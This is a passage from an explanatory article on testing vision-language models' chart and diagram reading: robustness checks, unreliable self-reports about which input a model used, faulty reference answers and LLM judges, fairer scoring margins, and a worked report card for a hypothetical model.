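| *ChartQA* | Open | 83.1% | 82.7% | 78.4% |
| CharXiv | Proprietary | 59.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% |
| CharXiv | Open | 35.2% | 37.5% | 34.6% |
| *ChartMuseum* | Proprietary | 56.7% | 57.1% | 44.7% |
| *ChartMuseum* | Open | 27.5% | 26.7% | 23.5% |

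The largest drops were on *ChartMuseum*, which relies most on visual judgement. GPT-5.4 fell from 70.4% to 55.4% there, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 73.2% to 52.9%.

Memory probably explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy on the new versions. When the proprietary models had answered correctly on the original *ChartMuseum* chart, they got the new version right in 57.9% of cases, wrongly repeated their old answer in 9.4% and gave a new wrong answer in 32.7%. Some of the new versions were also harder. In one line chart, the peak moved to a month without a label on the axis, so the model had to work out the month from the neighbouring ones.

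An inconsistent model, right about some charts and wrong about similar ones, will also lose some correct answers and gain others when the data changes, even if it uses no shortcut. On CharXiv, the proprietary models got 27% of the new versions wrong where they had answered the original correctly. Their average score was still slightly higher with the new data, so they must have got roughly 45% of the new versions right where they had failed the original.

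Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ChartR*, kept the data and altered the image. They made four versions of each of 200 charts: blurred, noisy, with a watermark, and without the printed numbers. For four models from 2025, blur, noise and watermarks changed the share of correct final answers by at most 5.5 points in either direction. Removing the numbers had a much larger effect on three of them:

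| Model | Original chart | Printed numbers removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 90.5% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.0% | 46.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.5% | 38.0% |

Two models with the same score on the original charts turned out to be 41.5 points apart once they had to use the axis.

*ChartR* also divides each question into 4 to 10 sub-questions, such as reading the values, finding the two smallest and adding them. This lets a tester see which step failed first. Reading the values was the main weak point. For two older models, replacing misread values with the correct ones fixed 70% to 95% of the errors in later steps, such as comparing and calculating.

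### Asking a model which input it used

When a model is given both a matrix and a drawing, a tester could ask which one its answer depends on. Javadov and colleagues tested how reliable the model's reply is. They had the model state what it would have answered from each input alone, then removed one input at a time to see what it actually answered.

On the maximum-flow problems, the models predicted in 88.3% of cases that either input alone would have led to the same answer, but this was true in 54.6%. Only the matrix reproduced the answer in about 29% of cases, and the models predicted this in about 6%.

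The models did no better at predicting the effect of an input they hadn't seen yet. When given only the matrix or only the drawing, the typical model predicted that seeing the other one would never change its answer, but adding it changed 34.4% of the answers. The matrix and the drawing contain the same network, so the prediction would be reasonable if the models read both correctly, but they don't take their own misreadings into account.

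When the prompt contained both inputs, asking for the report lowered the eight open models' accuracy on maximum flow by a median of 18.4 points. Testers should therefore collect the reports in a separate run.

Models' reports of which input decided their answer were more useful for locating the evidence. A small test used 55 driving questions, with six camera views split into two sets, only one of which showed the answer. When a model named a single set as decisive, it named the right one 97.3% of the time. In a flow problem, both inputs contain the answer, so removing one is a much better test of whether the model relies on it than asking the model.

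### Wrong references and wrong judges

Some of a model's recorded errors are really errors in the test. Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *HakushoBench*, wrote 2,053 questions about charts and tables from Japanese government reports. Gemini 3 Pro got about 94% right. The researchers then looked at 50 of its wrong answers by hand:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Perception error | 22 |
| Ambiguous reference answer | 13 |
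| Correct answer marked wrong by the judge | 9 |
| Reasoning error | 3 |
| Misread text, miscount or missing knowledge | 3 |

Of the 50 sampled answers marked wrong, 22 involved misreading and 22 were badly scored. If the sample is typical and the model's answer was acceptable in all 22 badly scored cases, its real error rate is about 3.6% instead of 6.5%. Misreading would then account for 79% of the 28 real mistakes, compared with 44% of all 50 cases.

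Faulty scoring matters most for the best models. If it lowers every model's score by about three points, it accounts for nearly half the errors of a model that scores 94%, but only a small part of those of a model that scores 59%. It can also easily reverse the order of two models near the top.

The judge was another language model, GPT-5.1, which was given the reference answer but not the chart. In a check of 100 answers from all the models, its verdict matched a person's on 95, and in the other five cases it had rejected an answer that the person accepted. Sugiura and colleagues didn't examine the Gemini answers marked correct in the same way, so a few of those may be wrong.

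*HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of visual perception, reports that many apparent perception failures in its pilot phase came from questions that left something unspecified. The team rewrote these questions until independent annotators agreed on what they meant. In a similar check, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 groups of questions, even though people had already done well on the original question in each group. Having a second person answer every question without seeing the reference answer catches many of these problems before any model is tested.

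### When a 5% margin is wrong

The 5% margin of relaxed accuracy is too loose when all the values are close together. If three bars have values of 96, 98 and 99, a model that reads the wrong bar every time still gets full marks. The margin is also too loose for anything a reader can count or copy. If the correct answer is 40, a count of 38 passes, and so does a maximum flow of 42 computed from a misread capacity.

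As earlier examples showed, the margin is too strict for short bars without printed values and for differences between similar values.

The result can even depend on the unit. A 5% margin is 1 °C for a temperature of 20 °C, but 3.4 °F, or 1.9 °C, for the same temperature given as 68 °F.

A fairer margin depends on how the reader gets the number:

| What the question asks for | Fairer rule |
|---|---|
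| A printed value, year, count or capacity | Exact match |
| A result calculated from printed values | Exact match after any rounding the question asks for |
| An unlabelled mark on a linear axis | A fixed distance, such as 2% of the axis range |
| An unlabelled mark on a logarithmic axis | A fixed ratio |
| The difference between two unlabelled marks | Twice the distance allowed for one mark |

On an axis from 0 to 100, the 2% margin accepts 8 to 12 for a bar of 10 and 88 to 92 for a bar of 90. The 5% rule accepts 9.5 to 10.5 and 85.5 to 94.5 for the same bars. Testers can determine the right size for the margin by measuring how precisely people read the same charts.

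### A report card for one model

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a hypothetical model, M, solves maximum-flow problems. The tester uses 200 networks, each with 8 nodes, 14 arrows and a two-digit answer. In 100 "easy" networks, M can reach the maximum by sending flow along one route after another, while in 100 "hard" ones it also has to reroute some of the flow it has already sent. A program draws each network twice, once with no crossing arrows ("tidy") and once with many ("tangled"), for a total of 400 drawings.

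M gets 55% of them right. The full report card looks like this, with 100 drawings in each column:

| Measure | Easy, tidy | Easy, tangled | Hard, tidy | Hard, tangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the drawing | 78 | 41 | 66 | 35 |
| Right in all four runs | 70 | 28 | 52 | 21 |
| Right from the correct text | 97 | 97 | 85 | 85 |
| Average F1, with capacities | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Exact transcriptions | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
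| **Wrong from the drawing** | **22** | **59** | **34** | **65** |
| Misread, but solved from text | 15 | 54 | 12 | 45 |
| Read correctly, but not solved from text | 2 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Misread and not solved from text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Composition failure | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

All the numbers except those in the second row come from the first of the four runs. With 100 drawings per column, a score such as 66 has a margin of error of about 9 points.

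Tangling the drawings adds 37 wrong answers on the easy networks and 31 on the hard ones. Making the calculation harder adds only 12 on the tidy drawings and 6 on the tangled ones. So M's main weakness is following lines that cross. The F1 of 0.91 corresponds to only 40 exact transcriptions out of 100, so it understates this problem.

On the hard, tidy networks, by contrast, M read the network correctly in 19 of its 34 failures. In 11 of those 19, it couldn't solve the problem from text either. The other 8 are composition failures.

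A user can also infer from the card how to handle each weakness. If a program calculated the flow from M's own transcriptions, it would get at least 80 of the hard, tidy problems right, compared with M's 66. On the hard, tangled drawings, the same program would be guaranteed only 40 correct answers, so the user would do better to supply the network as text, from which M solves 85.
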